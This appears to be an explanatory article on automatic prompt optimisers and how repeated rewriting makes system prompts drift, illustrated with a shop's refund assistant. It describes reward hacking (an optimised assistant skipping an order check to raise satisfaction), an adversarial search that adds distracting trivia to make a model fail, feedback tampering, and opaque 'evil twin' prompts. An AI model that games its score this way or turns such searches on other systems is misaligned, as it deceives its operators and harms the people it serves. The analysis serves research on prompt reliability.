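# Drift, manipulation and extraction risks in automatically optimised prompts

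## What is an automatically optimised prompt, and what counts as drift?

Most products that run on a large language model begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user message and that the customer never sees. It may set out the assistant's job, its tone, the tools it can use and the facts it should not reveal. People used to write all such prompts by hand, and many still do, trying one wording, reading the answers and trying another. A prompt optimiser is a program, often itself a language model, that automates this work by proposing revisions of a prompt, scoring them and selecting among them. An optimised prompt is one that such a program has produced or revised.

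Suppose a shop uses an assistant to handle refunds. Its system prompt contains three instructions: answer customers' questions about refunds, check the order before promising a refund, and keep the fraud threshold confidential. Staff examine claims above this threshold, say £200, by hand. The owner wants better results and gives the prompt to an optimiser, whose only measure of success is a customer-satisfaction score between 0 and 1 for each conversation. The optimiser receives no data on how often the assistant checked an order or revealed the threshold.

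### The optimisation loop

The procedure hardly varies from one optimiser to the next. MLflow's *Prompt Optimization*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, boils it down to four steps: evaluate, analyse failures, generate candidates, select and repeat. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a fuller version, modelled on an earlier optimiser called PE2. It runs roughly like this:

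1. Start from a base prompt for the task. In the shop, that is the three instructions.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a set of training examples and score the answers.
3. Collect the examples that went wrong.
4. Put the current prompt and the failures into a meta-prompt, which asks a second model to work out what caused the failures and to write revised prompts.
5. Score the revisions on separate validation examples and keep the best.
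6. Return to step 2 or stop. The winning prompt then faces a test set that played no part in the search.

The experiment used 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for training and half for validation, and stopped after three iterations. With 100 examples, the winning prompt was therefore chosen using 50. The meta-prompt also included an instruction for the second model, which writes the revisions, to preserve the task and the output format. The selection step chose prompts by validation accuracy and did not enforce this instruction.

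Written as mathematics, the loop searches for

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu\big(F(x;p),\,m\big)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is a prompt and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts the optimiser can choose from. An input, such as a customer's message, is $x$, and $m$ is whatever the scorer needs besides the output, such as a correct solution or a marking rubric. The pair $(x, m)$ is drawn from $\mathcal{T}$, the distribution of tasks the system is supposed to face. $F(x;p)$ is the system's output for $x$ under $p$, and $\mu$ turns that output into a number between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{T}$, and "arg max" picks the prompt with the highest average, $p^{*}$.

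*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula in which the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can also vary. It also limits the number of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring. *RIOT* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average over all possible tasks with a sum over $N$ examples, which a program can compute.

The search starts from the owner's original prompt, but the formula does not include that prompt. If one revision has lost the shop's second instruction and another has kept it, the search selects whichever scores higher.

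The function $\mu$ is a proxy metric, the measurable score that an optimiser uses in place of the result the owner wants. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes the intended reward of answer $y$ as $R(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\hat{R}(x,y)$, and acknowledges that a true reward is an idealisation. The proxy and the intended reward can differ in the shop, where a customer who hears that the money is on its way may be satisfied even if nobody checked the order. The paper also notes that a bad instruction in a shared prompt matters more than a bad answer in one chat because it affects a whole class of future answers. But a prompt is text, so its owner can store versions, compare them and roll back.

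### Three families of optimiser

The oldest family of methods searches over individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The usual example is AutoPrompt, from 2020. *LatentPrompt* (2025) describes it as working on masked language models, which fill in a blanked-out word. AutoPrompt computed gradients for the tokens in the prompt (estimates of how changing each one would move the score) and swapped in the replacements that helped most. The resulting tokens don't have to form a sentence. The method needs access to the model's internals, which Zhou and colleagues point out is a serious limitation with modern models that outsiders can reach only through an online interface.

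*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes soft prompts as learned "virtual tokens", strings of numbers placed in front of the input that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay frozen. Because a soft prompt has no wording, nobody can read it to check whether an instruction has survived, and the owner can only observe what the system does.

The methods that matter most for the refund assistant use a language model to revise the prompt in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues summarise the early ones. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) gives a model a few input-output pairs, has it generate instructions that would fit them, and selects the best one without refining it further. OPRO uses a meta-prompt to improve an initial prompt step by step. TextGrad uses written criticism in place of a gradient. The criticism describes how the prompt should change,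 and a model makes the change.

An optimiser can produce a prompt that does worse on new questions than the one it started from. Zhou and colleagues' comparison shows this, although its methods and models are now outdated. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the questions and GPT-4o revised the prompts. TextGrad's prompts raised accuracy on an object-counting task from 71.0% to 88.3%, but lowered it from 76.1% to 71.9% on a task about understanding dates.

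The boundaries between these families are not sharp. Some optimisers use reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and some change only the worked examples that accompany the instructions. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) cites a taxonomy that also sorts optimisers by objective, including task performance, safety and generalisability. So the shop's owner chose to optimise for a single satisfaction score, which the technique does not require.

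### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines evolutionary search with revisions by a language model, without changing the model's weights. Before the first round, it splits the available examples into a feedback set, which guides the revisions, and a validation set, which it uses to compare prompts. It then scores the starting prompt on every validation example and adds that prompt to a pool of candidates.

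GEPA begins each round by choosing a parent prompt. It keeps the candidates that have the top score on at least one validation example, then drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every example. Suppose there are three versions of the refund prompt and three validation conversations. Version A has the top score on two conversations and version B on the other. Version C has none, so GEPA drops it. GEPA then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A prompt with an unusual strength can therefore still be chosen as a parent, even if its average score is poor. In a test on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues report an average score of 61.28 with this rule, against 54.89 when the search always built on the single best candidate.

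If the system contains several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time, in rotation. It draws a few examples from the feedback set (three in the paper's experiments), runs the system with the parent prompt and records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. A feedback function then returns a score and, if available, text that explains it, such as a compiler's error message, a list of failed criteria or a human grader's comment. Anyone who can tamper with that text can influence the next prompt.

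A reflection model receives all of this together with the current prompt. Its meta-prompt contains instructions to describe the task in detail, include any strategy that seems to generalise, and add "niche and domain specific factual information" to the new prompt, on the grounds that the assistant may not have it later. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it if the average score has not improved. Otherwise, GEPA adds it to the pool, records its parentage, and scores it on the full validation set. When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

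If one conversation in a hundred touches on the shop's fraud threshold, about 97% of random draws of three conversations will include none that do (0.99 cubed). In the remaining 3%, a satisfaction score would probably not reflect a leak.

Optimised prompts look very different from the prompts they started as. For one step of a question-answering system, the starting prompt was a single sentence asking for a search query. GEPA's version contained several headed sections of advice, including a sample query about the population of Madeira. Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, while TextGrad reached 59.14 and MIPROv2, an optimiser that tunes instructions and examples together, reached 58.67. The GEPA runs in that comparison cost $86.

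The developers tested their own method, on two small models, but the paper does include an unfavourable result. A variant that merges prompts from separate lineages lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 36.90 to 28.23. Because the starting prompt stays in the pool, the selected prompt cannot have scored below it on the validation set. The loss appeared only on the test set, which consists of constraints that were not used during optimisation. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the loss to how they divided the budget between revising and merging prompts.

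GEPA is also the optimiser that appears most often in 2026 tooling. DSPy's *Optimizers*, the selection guide of a widely used open-source framework, offers GEPA, MIPROv2, SIMBA and COPRO for tuning instructions, and only GEPA uses written feedback on each part of the program. MLflow's *Optimize Prompts* supports GEPA and Metaprompting, and Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* offers GEPA to the company's customers. According to GEPA's *Showcase*, the project's own list of success stories, Google ships it in its Agent Development Kit to refine agents' system instructions, and Dropbox, Nubank and Microsoft AI have used it. Google's use is closer to the refund example, because the other three optimised the prompt of a judge, a model that grades text, rather than that of an assistant that talks to customers.

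### Four changes that go by the name of drift

Published definitions of "prompt drift" conflict, including those from Arize and Agenta, two companies that sell monitoring tools. Arize's *What Is Prompt Drift?* defines it as the accumulated change to a prompt's text through dozens of small edits over months, and says the term refers to the text, not the outcome. Agenta's *Prompt Drift* (2026) defines it as a gradual change in a model's output while the prompt stays the same, and calls damage from an edit "prompt regression". PromptLayer's *Prompt drift* uses the term to cover new model versions, new kinds of user query and altered system messages.

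Researchers also use "drift" inconsistently. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses "prompt drift" to mean a series of apparently harmless fixes that together substantially change what a system does. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* is about minimal edits to a template that suddenly break the output format. In one paper, Zhou and colleagues use "semantic drift" to mean both worse results on cases that used to succeed and the overwriting of important content in the prompt. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses "prompt-to-prompt drift" to mean the distance between one user message and the next, which has nothing to do with system prompts.

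Four separate things can change: the text of the prompt, its meaning, the system's behaviour, and the underlying model. Meaning drift is a change in what the prompt instructs, relative to what its owner intended. Behavioural drift is a change in what the system does, whether or not the prompt's meaning has changed. The distinction matters because text, meaning and behaviour can each change while the other two, and the model, stay the same.

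Drift in a prompt's text is the simple case, as when "Check the order before promising a refund" becomes "Before you promise a refund, check the order." The instruction is the same and the assistant may well behave as before, though only a test can confirm that.

A prompt's meaning can drift while its wording stays the same. Suppose the shop's finance team renames the £200 figure the "review limit" and now uses "fraud threshold" for the number of claims a customer may make in a year. The prompt's third instruction then no longer covers the figure the owner meant to protect. If no customer asks about either number, the assistant's replies stay the same, and the change can't be detected from the logs.

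An assistant's behaviour can change while its prompt and model stay the same. For example, if the shop's order database starts to time out, the assistant may begin to promise refunds without a completed check. A different mix of customer messages can have a similar effect. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the inputs of three language tasks with typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Most of these changes lowered the scores of automatically generated prompts, although a few did no harm or even helped. The abstract describes the changes as modifications to the prompt, but they were made to the task input. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2, so the effect may differ in size on current models.

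A change of model is also usually noticed through behaviour. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores for the same items over about a month. For most of them, scores changed less over the month than they differed between chatbots. The exception was Mistral, whose average drift on presidential actions rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system.

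An agent can appear to drift partly because its prompt was vague and left out an instruction the owner had in mind. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies agents that stray from the goal in a fixed system prompt over the course of a run. In one simulation, GPT-5-Mini kept to its goal consistently only after the prompt stated that it had to use the entire budget, including the stocks it already held. Most other models behaved much the same with or without that instruction.

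An optimiser tends to change several of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell which has changed. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to search for additions, such as trivia, that would make a model fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mentioned honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy over 150 attempts fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder for the final answer instead of the answer itself. The paper presents this as a case where the task stayed the same and only distractions were added.

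That is mostly fair, but the search had also changed the format instruction. The original was to give the answer in a certain format, while the new version was to format it "exactly as" the placeholder, which is easier to take literally. A reader who knows what the owner wanted sees the same instruction in both, but it is less clear whether they mean the same thing to a model.

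## How does repeated rewriting change what a prompt means?

Agrawal and colleagues found their prompt about honey and sleeping dolphins through a search designed to do damage. Ordinary optimisation can also change a prompt's meaning by dropping an instruction, overwriting an earlier fix, broadening a rule too much, or reducing detailed guidance to a vague summary.

### Dropping what the score ignores

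Nothing in the shop's optimiser protects the line about the fraud threshold. A rewrite without it can get the same satisfaction score as a rewrite with it, and the optimiser then picks between them by chance. The revising model may leave the line out simply because none of the failures it has just processed involved fraud.

Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose that each rewrite drops the line with probability 0.05, independently of the other rewrites, and that no later rewrite puts it back. The 0.05 is an invented figure. The chance that the line survives 20 rewrites is then

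$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

By the fourteenth rewrite, the line is more likely to be gone than present. If the order check independently faces the same risk, the chance that both instructions survive all 20 rewrites is about 0.13. These odds depend on the number of rewrites between the owner's original and the winning prompt, which can be far smaller than the number of candidates the optimiser tried. A run that tests fifty candidates might return a prompt only three rewrites away from the original, and the line would survive those with probability 0.86.

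The independence assumption is doubtful because the same revising model works from the same meta-prompt in every round. It may well treat a given line the same way each time, either keeping it throughout or dropping it in the first round.

The calculation also assumes that losing the instruction makes no difference to the score. That is doubtful for the order check, which keeps customers waiting. Say that rewrites without the check are twice as likely to pass selection. The chance of losing it at each accepted rewrite goes up from 0.05 to 0.10/1.05, or about 0.095, and its chance of surviving 20 of them falls to about 0.14. (A score that goes up because the assistant skips part of the job is an example of reward hacking, which has a section of its own below.)

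Testing instructions one at a time can also mislead. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), which models how people maintain instruction files for coding agents, points out that several instructions may cover the same constraint. Removing any one of them then appears harmless, but removing them all does real harm. If the refund prompt also contained the line "never confirm a refund without an order status", testing this line and the order check separately could make both seem unnecessary.

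The same paper describes how prompts can also grow. In its model, deleting an instruction safely requires knowing why somebody wrote it, and that knowledge fades with time, so old instructions pile up. An optimiser works without that knowledge from the start.

### Overwriting earlier fixes

An instruction that once raised the score can also disappear if the optimiser has stopped testing the cases it was for. Suppose the shop optimises its prompt in January, when many customers are returning presents, and the prompt gains a line about refunding gift-card purchases to the card. In March the shop optimises again, this time on complaints about late parcels, and the revising model drops the gift-card line while reorganising the prompt. The score doesn't change, because none of the March conversations involves a gift card.

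Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, measured this kind of loss. They optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B on three tasks in order: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports (FinQA), and answering multiple-choice biology questions. The usual optimisation loop tests a rewrite only on the current task. After the biology stage, GEPA's score on FinQA had dropped by 25.10 percentage points. ACE, a method that adds notes to a prompt instead of rewriting it, lost 9.43 points.

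How much an optimiser forgets seems to depend heavily on the tasks. GEPA lost only 0.49 points on tool use after learning finance, but an average of 11.82 points on the two earlier tasks after the biology stage. Forgetting is not limited to prompt optimisation. GRPO, which trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning, lost an average of 8.32 points on the same two tasks after the biology stage.

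Strictly, these scores show behavioural drift. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to rewriting that overwrote the earlier instructions. That is plausible, but a prompt could keep all its finance instructions and still do worse because the new biology material distracts the model.

Their own method, EFRE, keeps several prompts and picks one for each input. Before accepting a revision to a prompt, it tests the revision on up to 20 recent examples that the old prompt handled successfully, and the revision must keep at least 90% of the old score. With this check, and with the larger GPT-5.6-Luna writing the revisions, the loss on FinQA was 1.56 points. A check like this could protect the gift-card line if a gift-card conversation was among the examples, but not the fraud-threshold line, because the check relies on the same satisfaction score as everything else.

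### Stretching a rule too far

In one round, all three conversations that GEPA draws might involve a customer who has already given an order number and is annoyed when the assistant asks for it again. A good fix would be "do not ask for an order number twice", but the revising model might instead write "do not delay customers with checks". That would fix all three conversations but also cancel the owner's second instruction, which may still be there, unchanged, two paragraphs earlier in the prompt.

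Designers push optimisers towards general rules to stop them from memorising the training questions. The optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) is instructed to fix "the general rule that explains the failures" rather than patch individual items, and preferably to give no example at all. Liu and colleagues criticise the same fault in prompts that fill up with rules for particular cases. But the instructions in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* also warn against a general rule that demands step-by-step reasoning on every question, because it can lead the model to abandon a fact that it had recalled correctly.

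Repeated rewriting can turn a lesson from a few examples into a general instruction. Zhou and colleagues print the prompt that their optimiser, RIOT, produced for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. It includes an instruction to keep weekdays and weekends apart in calculations, presumably because a few training questions depended on that difference. The instruction does no harm in problems that don't involve days of the week, and Zhou and colleagues count it among the prompt's strengths. But a rule that the refund assistant had picked up from three bad weekends might do harm when applied to other cases.

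### Boiling detail down to a summary

A model rewriting a long prompt tends to summarise it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this "context collapse" when it happens suddenly. Their case study used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that keeps notes for a model and has a model rewrite them as it works through tasks. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email.

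At step 60, the agent's notes ran to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61, a single rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes at all.

That is one step of one case study, though Zhang and colleagues argue that any method that rewrites everything runs the same risk. Dynamic Cheatsheet also replaces its notes without first testing the new ones on separate examples. A prompt optimiser with a validation set would probably have rejected a version that lost nearly ten points, but it would have no reason to reject a summary that lost only the fraud threshold.

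Zhang and colleagues also ran a more systematic comparison with ACE, their own method. The agent completed 63.7% of AppWorld tasks without notes, 67.3% with full rewriting of the notes, and 76.2% with piece-by-piece additions. Full rewriting therefore produced about 30% of the gain that piece-by-piece additions did.

They call the gradual version "brevity bias" and cite work on generating software tests, where optimisers kept producing near-identical instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The shop's equivalent might be a two-page prompt, with instructions for each payment method and for lost parcels, that ends up as "Handle refunds efficiently and follow company policy". The owner could read that sentence and find nothing missing, since checking the order is company policy, but the model has never seen the policy.

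ACE avoids full rewrites by storing guidance as separate numbered entries. A model writes only the new entries, and ordinary software merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. This seems to reduce forgetting but not eliminate it, since ACE still lost 9.43 points on FinQA. Zhang and colleagues concede that a short, general instruction often works better for some tasks, including the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA.

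### RIOT: carrying old sentences forward

Zhou and colleagues compare semantic drift to the way a neural network loses old skills when it learns new ones. Their remedy borrows the idea of a residual connection, in which a network adds a layer's input back to its output so that the original signal isn't lost. RIOT does something similar with sentences:

1. Write three candidate revisions of the current prompt.
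2. Pick the one with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The theory is that unexpected text carries more information.
3. Split the old prompt and the chosen revision into sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with related content should get similar vectors.
4. Keep an old sentence if its similarity to at least one new sentence is 0.75 or more.
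5. Keep a new sentence if its similarity to every old sentence is below 0.5.
6. Join the sentences that are left.

Step 2 favours revisions that depart from the familiar, and the later steps limit how far they go. However, RIOT restores an instruction's old wording only when the revision has kept something very similar. If a revision deletes the order check completely, the old sentence has no close match, so step 4 drops it as well.

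An instruction can also be lost when the similarity between its old and new wording falls between the two thresholds. Suppose the revision turns "Check the order before promising a refund" into "Look up the purchase first", and the embedding model scores their similarity at 0.6 (a made-up number). The old sentence fails step 4 and the new one fails step 5, so both are dropped, even though the revising model had kept the instruction.

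RIOT scored 81.2% on GSM8K with its residual connection and 68.8% without it. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic drift occurs during optimisation. The difference is large, but it comes from 100 test questions on one task. The five repeat runs used a fixed prompt, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if RIOT searched for a prompt again.

The test measured maths accuracy, not whether rewriting preserved the instructions. The winning prompt contains no instruction to solve a problem. One of its sentences begins "The prompt should make sure to maintain arithmetic consistency", which reads like a note to the prompt's editor that ended up in the prompt by mistake.

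The choice of embedding model mattered even more than the residual connection. With an older embedding model, accuracy fell to 60.2%, the same as the starting prompt's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the older model's weakness at telling similar sentences apart. If it rated almost all sentences as alike, RIOT would have rejected every new sentence and left the prompt unchanged.

### Sem-DPO: putting a number on drift

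RIOT uses similarity to decide which sentences to keep, while *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how far a whole prompt has moved from the original. In *Sem-DPO*, a model rewrites a user's short request to an image generator to get a better picture. In one example, "Realistic robotic spider poster" gains the words "highly detailed, digital art by".

The starting point is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Here each output is a rewritten prompt, and an automatic scorer picks the winner by judging the resulting images. Ordinary DPO ignores whether the winner still means what the user asked for. Sem-DPO defines drift as the cosine distance between embeddings of the original prompt $x$ and the preferred rewrite $y$, and gives each training pair a weight that shrinks as drift grows:

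$$d(x,y)=1-\cos\big(e(x),e(y)\big),\qquad W=\exp(-\alpha\,d(x,y))$$

Here $e$ is the embedding model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha=8$, the value in the main experiments, a rewrite at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.45 and one at distance 0.3 has 0.09. The rewriting model therefore learns little from winning rewrites that drifted far. However, the penalty applies only during training and does not limit what the model writes afterwards.

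Mohamed and colleagues tested two rewriting models on three sets of 200 prompts and used CLIP scores to measure how well each image matched the user's request. In all six comparisons, DPO's images matched the request less well than images made from the user's own words. Sem-DPO scored higher than DPO in all six and higher than the user's own words in four. Its advantage over DPO ranges from 2.3% to 9.8% in the full results, although the abstract gives 8–12%.

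Low values of $\alpha$ behaved much like ordinary DPO. The CLIP score varied only slightly, peaking at about 0.272 with $\alpha=4$, then falling to 0.270 at 8 and 0.266 at 15, where the penalty suppressed too many useful examples.

The abstract also claims a provable bound on how far the prompts can drift, but the proof doesn't limit the prompt's drift. It shows only that the image's distance from the original request is at most the prompt's drift plus the image generator's own error. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee depends on cosine distance reflecting meaning. That assumption may be good enough for a picture of a spider, where a few extra adjectives do little damage, but changing a single word can make a system prompt wrong.

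### Limits on distance

A stricter approach is to reject any rewrite that moves too far. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, do this for small models that run on phones and similar devices. POaaS works on the user's question, not the system prompt. Specialist models correct typos, reword unclear questions and add up to three relevant facts, and the system then measures how far each edit has strayed from what the user typed:

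$$D=1-(0.5\,S_{\text{seq}}+0.3\,S_{\text{jac}}+0.2\,S_{\text{tok}})$$

$S_{\text{seq}}$ compares the two texts as sequences of characters. $S_{\text{jac}}$ measures the overlap in three-character strings and in pairs of neighbouring words. $S_{\text{tok}}$ measures the overlap in single words, with common words like "the" counting a fifth as much as others. If fewer than 80% of the numbers, quotations, web addresses and capitalised names remain, $D$ rises by up to 0.2. The normal limit is 0.08 for a reworded question and 0.15 for a typo correction, and somewhat higher for messy input. If every edit fails, the model gets the original question.

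With Llama-3.2-3B, POaaS raised average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.7% to 66.0%. Three search-based optimisers lowered it to between 48.8% and 59.8% and made the prompts thousands of tokens longer. The comparison put the search-based optimisers at a disadvantage, because the same small model had to do the optimising. It also does not show that the distance limit helped, because Shim and colleagues tested removing each specialist model but did not test removing the limit.

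POaaS compares every edit with the user's original text, and handles each question only once. An optimiser that rewrites the same prompt again and again could instead compare each version with the one just before it. The refund instruction might then go through these versions:

- Check the order before promising a refund.
- Check the order, where possible, before promising a refund.
- Where possible, look at the order before promising a refund.
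- Where it helps, look at the order before promising a refund.
- Where it helps the customer, look at the order when promising a refund.

Each edit is modest, but by the end the check is optional and the assistant may make the promise before checking. If each of $n$ steps can move the prompt by up to $\delta$, together they can move it by up to $n\delta$. Twenty steps of 0.05 can therefore move it by 1.0, which on a scale like that of POaaS means it has nothing in common with the original.

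*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about limits on the number of edits, adds that one "edit" can replace a large block of text, and recommends recording the cumulative change. Measuring every version against the original catches such changes, but a limit tight enough to protect the order check would also rule out improvements like GEPA's, which turned a one-sentence prompt into several headed sections.

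Even when measured against the original prompt, distance is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting "not" from the instruction "Do not promise a refund before the order check is complete" gives a drift of about 0.075 by the POaaS formula, if "not" is treated as a common word. That is within even the strictest limit, and the drift would be smaller still in a longer prompt. Harmlessly rewording the instruction as "Before you promise a refund, check the order" gives a drift of roughly 0.55, far over every limit. POaaS also has separate models that check whether an edit is faithful, and they might catch the missing "not".

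Embeddings handle a change of word order better, but comparing them can also miss a deleted "not". The two sentences about promising a refund share their topic and all their other words, so their vectors are likely to be close, and closer still if a single vector represents an entire prompt. This is an inference from how embeddings work, which neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mohamed and colleagues tested.

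If a revision dropped a "not", RIOT would probably treat the two sentences as a match and keep the older one, which would happen to preserve the meaning. By the same logic, if the owner's original had left out a "not" by accident and a revision added it, RIOT would undo the correction.

Other designs don't depend on distance. *SPLICE* (2026) divides a prompt into blocks and lets the owner freeze some of them so they can't be edited. The shop could freeze its second and third instructions, but a new line elsewhere could still contradict them. *CAPO* (2026) instead subtracts a weighted penalty for broken constraints when it ranks prompts. Skipping the order check would then carry its own penalty, as long as the owner has listed the check as a constraint and can detect when the assistant skips it.

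### When the owner wanted the change

A fair objection is that the argument so far assumes the original prompt's meaning must be preserved. The owner wrote the three instructions as a first attempt and used an optimiser to improve them, which it could hardly do if their meaning could never change.

The experiments give this objection some support. When Liu and colleagues allowed no loss on old examples, their method gained 11.46 points on biology. With a tolerance of 10%, it gained 19.52 points, and the earlier tasks lost an average of 0.31 points instead of 3.78. Removing the check on old examples led to a smaller gain on biology and larger losses on earlier tasks than the 10% tolerance did. RIOT scored 11.2 points lower on GSM8K when the setting that controls how much old text survives was raised until the method kept practically every old sentence.

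An optimiser can raise a prompt's score by adding instructions that the owner never asked for. In a shop's customer service prompt scored on satisfaction, it might find that many customers who ask for a refund would be happier with an exchange, and add an instruction to offer one. The owner may welcome this. The optimiser might also add "offer a £10 voucher to anyone who is still unhappy". Satisfaction rises again, but the shop is now giving away money that nobody agreed to spend. Because both additions raise the score, the optimiser cannot tell the welcome one from the other. The owner could easily tell them apart, but only by comparing the new prompt with the old one.

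## Does a prompt's wording tell you what it will do?

Comparing the new prompt with the old one protects the shop only if the wording is a good guide to how the assistant will behave. It may not be, because prompts that look unrelated can produce much the same answers, and rewording a prompt can change the answers even when the meaning stays the same.

### Gibberish that works

An opaque prompt steers a model reliably but makes little sense to a human reader. Searches over individual tokens often produce opaque prompts because their score doesn't reward readable text. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts that retrieve facts from OPT-1.3b, a small language model. To ask which continent a place is on, a person might write "X belongs to the continent of Y", where X is the place and the model fills in Y. AutoPrompt's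 version, "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y", worked better.

Across 24 kinds of fact, prompts from the token search averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for human-written prompts and 58.0% for soft prompts.

Kervadec and colleagues also tested whether prompts for the same kind of fact agreed more often in their answers when their embeddings were more similar. The correlation was 0.58 among human-written prompts, 0.64 among prompts from the token search and 0.78 among soft prompts. It was only 0.18 between human-written prompts and those from the token search, and about zero between human-written and soft prompts. So embedding similarity was a moderate guide to behaviour when both prompts were of the same type, but close to useless for comparing a human-written prompt with a machine-made one.

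### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for opaque substitutes for ordinary instructions. Their search works like this:

1. Take an ordinary prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process", and have the model write 100 answers to it.
2. Show the answers to GPT-4 and ask for a prompt that could have produced them. This guess is the starting point.
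3. For every position in the prompt, use gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the 100 answers more likely.
4. Try a selection of these replacements, keep the best, and go back to step 3.

For the prompt about stars, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search ended with "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

To compare prompts, Melamed and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers that the original prompt $p^{*}$ produces and those that another prompt $p$ produces:

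$$d_{KL}(p^{*}\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^{*})}\big[\log P(d\mid p^{*})-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

Here $d$ is an answer and $P(d\mid p)$ is the probability that the model writes it in response to $p$. In practice, the model answers the original prompt many times, and a program calculates how much more likely each answer was under the original than under the other prompt. The average logarithm of these ratios is an estimate of the divergence, which is zero only if each possible answer is equally likely under both prompts. Only the second term depends on $p$, so a search that maximises the probability of the 100 answers also minimises the estimated divergence.

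The gibberish about stars had a divergence of 4.4, which means a typical answer to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely under the gibberish than under the original. GPT-4's readable guess had a divergence of 16.3, which made such an answer about 12 million times less likely. The ratios are so large because small differences at each token multiply over a whole answer. In a 100-token answer, a divergence of 4.4 means each token is about 4% less likely on average.

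The main test used 100 instructions and Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. The search got closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did in 92% of comparisons. This is partly to be expected, because the search started from that guess and then optimised for the same measure used to compare them.

The twins also worked on models that were not used in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 twins, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Vicuna-7B, the model the twins came from, got it on only 71, so more than a quarter of the twins were imperfect substitutes even on that model. All of these models are now old, so the ratings are weak evidence of how current ones would react.

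### What a small divergence establishes

A very small divergence is strong evidence that the two prompts behave alike. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of any given kind of answer differs between them by at most $\sqrt{d_{KL}/2}$. If the divergence is 0.02 and the original prompt produces an apology in 30% of answers, the other prompt produces one in 20% to 40%.

The evil twins are nowhere near that. According to the abstract, they "provably elicit similar behavior", and the paper gives Pinsker's inequality as one reason for using KL divergence. But at a divergence of 4.4, the inequality limits the difference between two probabilities to 1.48, which rules nothing out because that difference can never exceed 1. The evidence that the twins work is that they beat readable paraphrases and that GPT-4 mostly approved of the responses.

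The direction of the comparison matters too. Suppose that the shop's original prompt never reveals the fraud threshold, while an optimised version reveals it in 1% of conversations and otherwise behaves identically. The divergence from the original to the optimised version is then

$$d_{KL}(p^{*}\,\|\,p)=-\log 0.99\approx 0.01$$

This looks like an excellent match because the formula averages over answers to the original prompt, and none of those contains the leak. If the shop averaged over the optimised prompt's answers instead, the divergence would be infinite in theory, but a sample of 100 answers would still miss the leak 37% of the time.

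The experiment with the twins also compared complete requests with nothing after them, whereas a system prompt comes before thousands of different customer messages. Two system prompts might match closely on questions about delivery times but not on questions about fraud, and an average over all messages would hide the difference if fraud questions are rare. A small value on one model also doesn't guarantee a small value on another.

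### How opaque are opaque prompts?

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, argue that these prompts are less mysterious than they look. They recorded how a model continued fragments of Wikipedia sentences, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main results come from 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, a small open model. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among stray symbols and ended in "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

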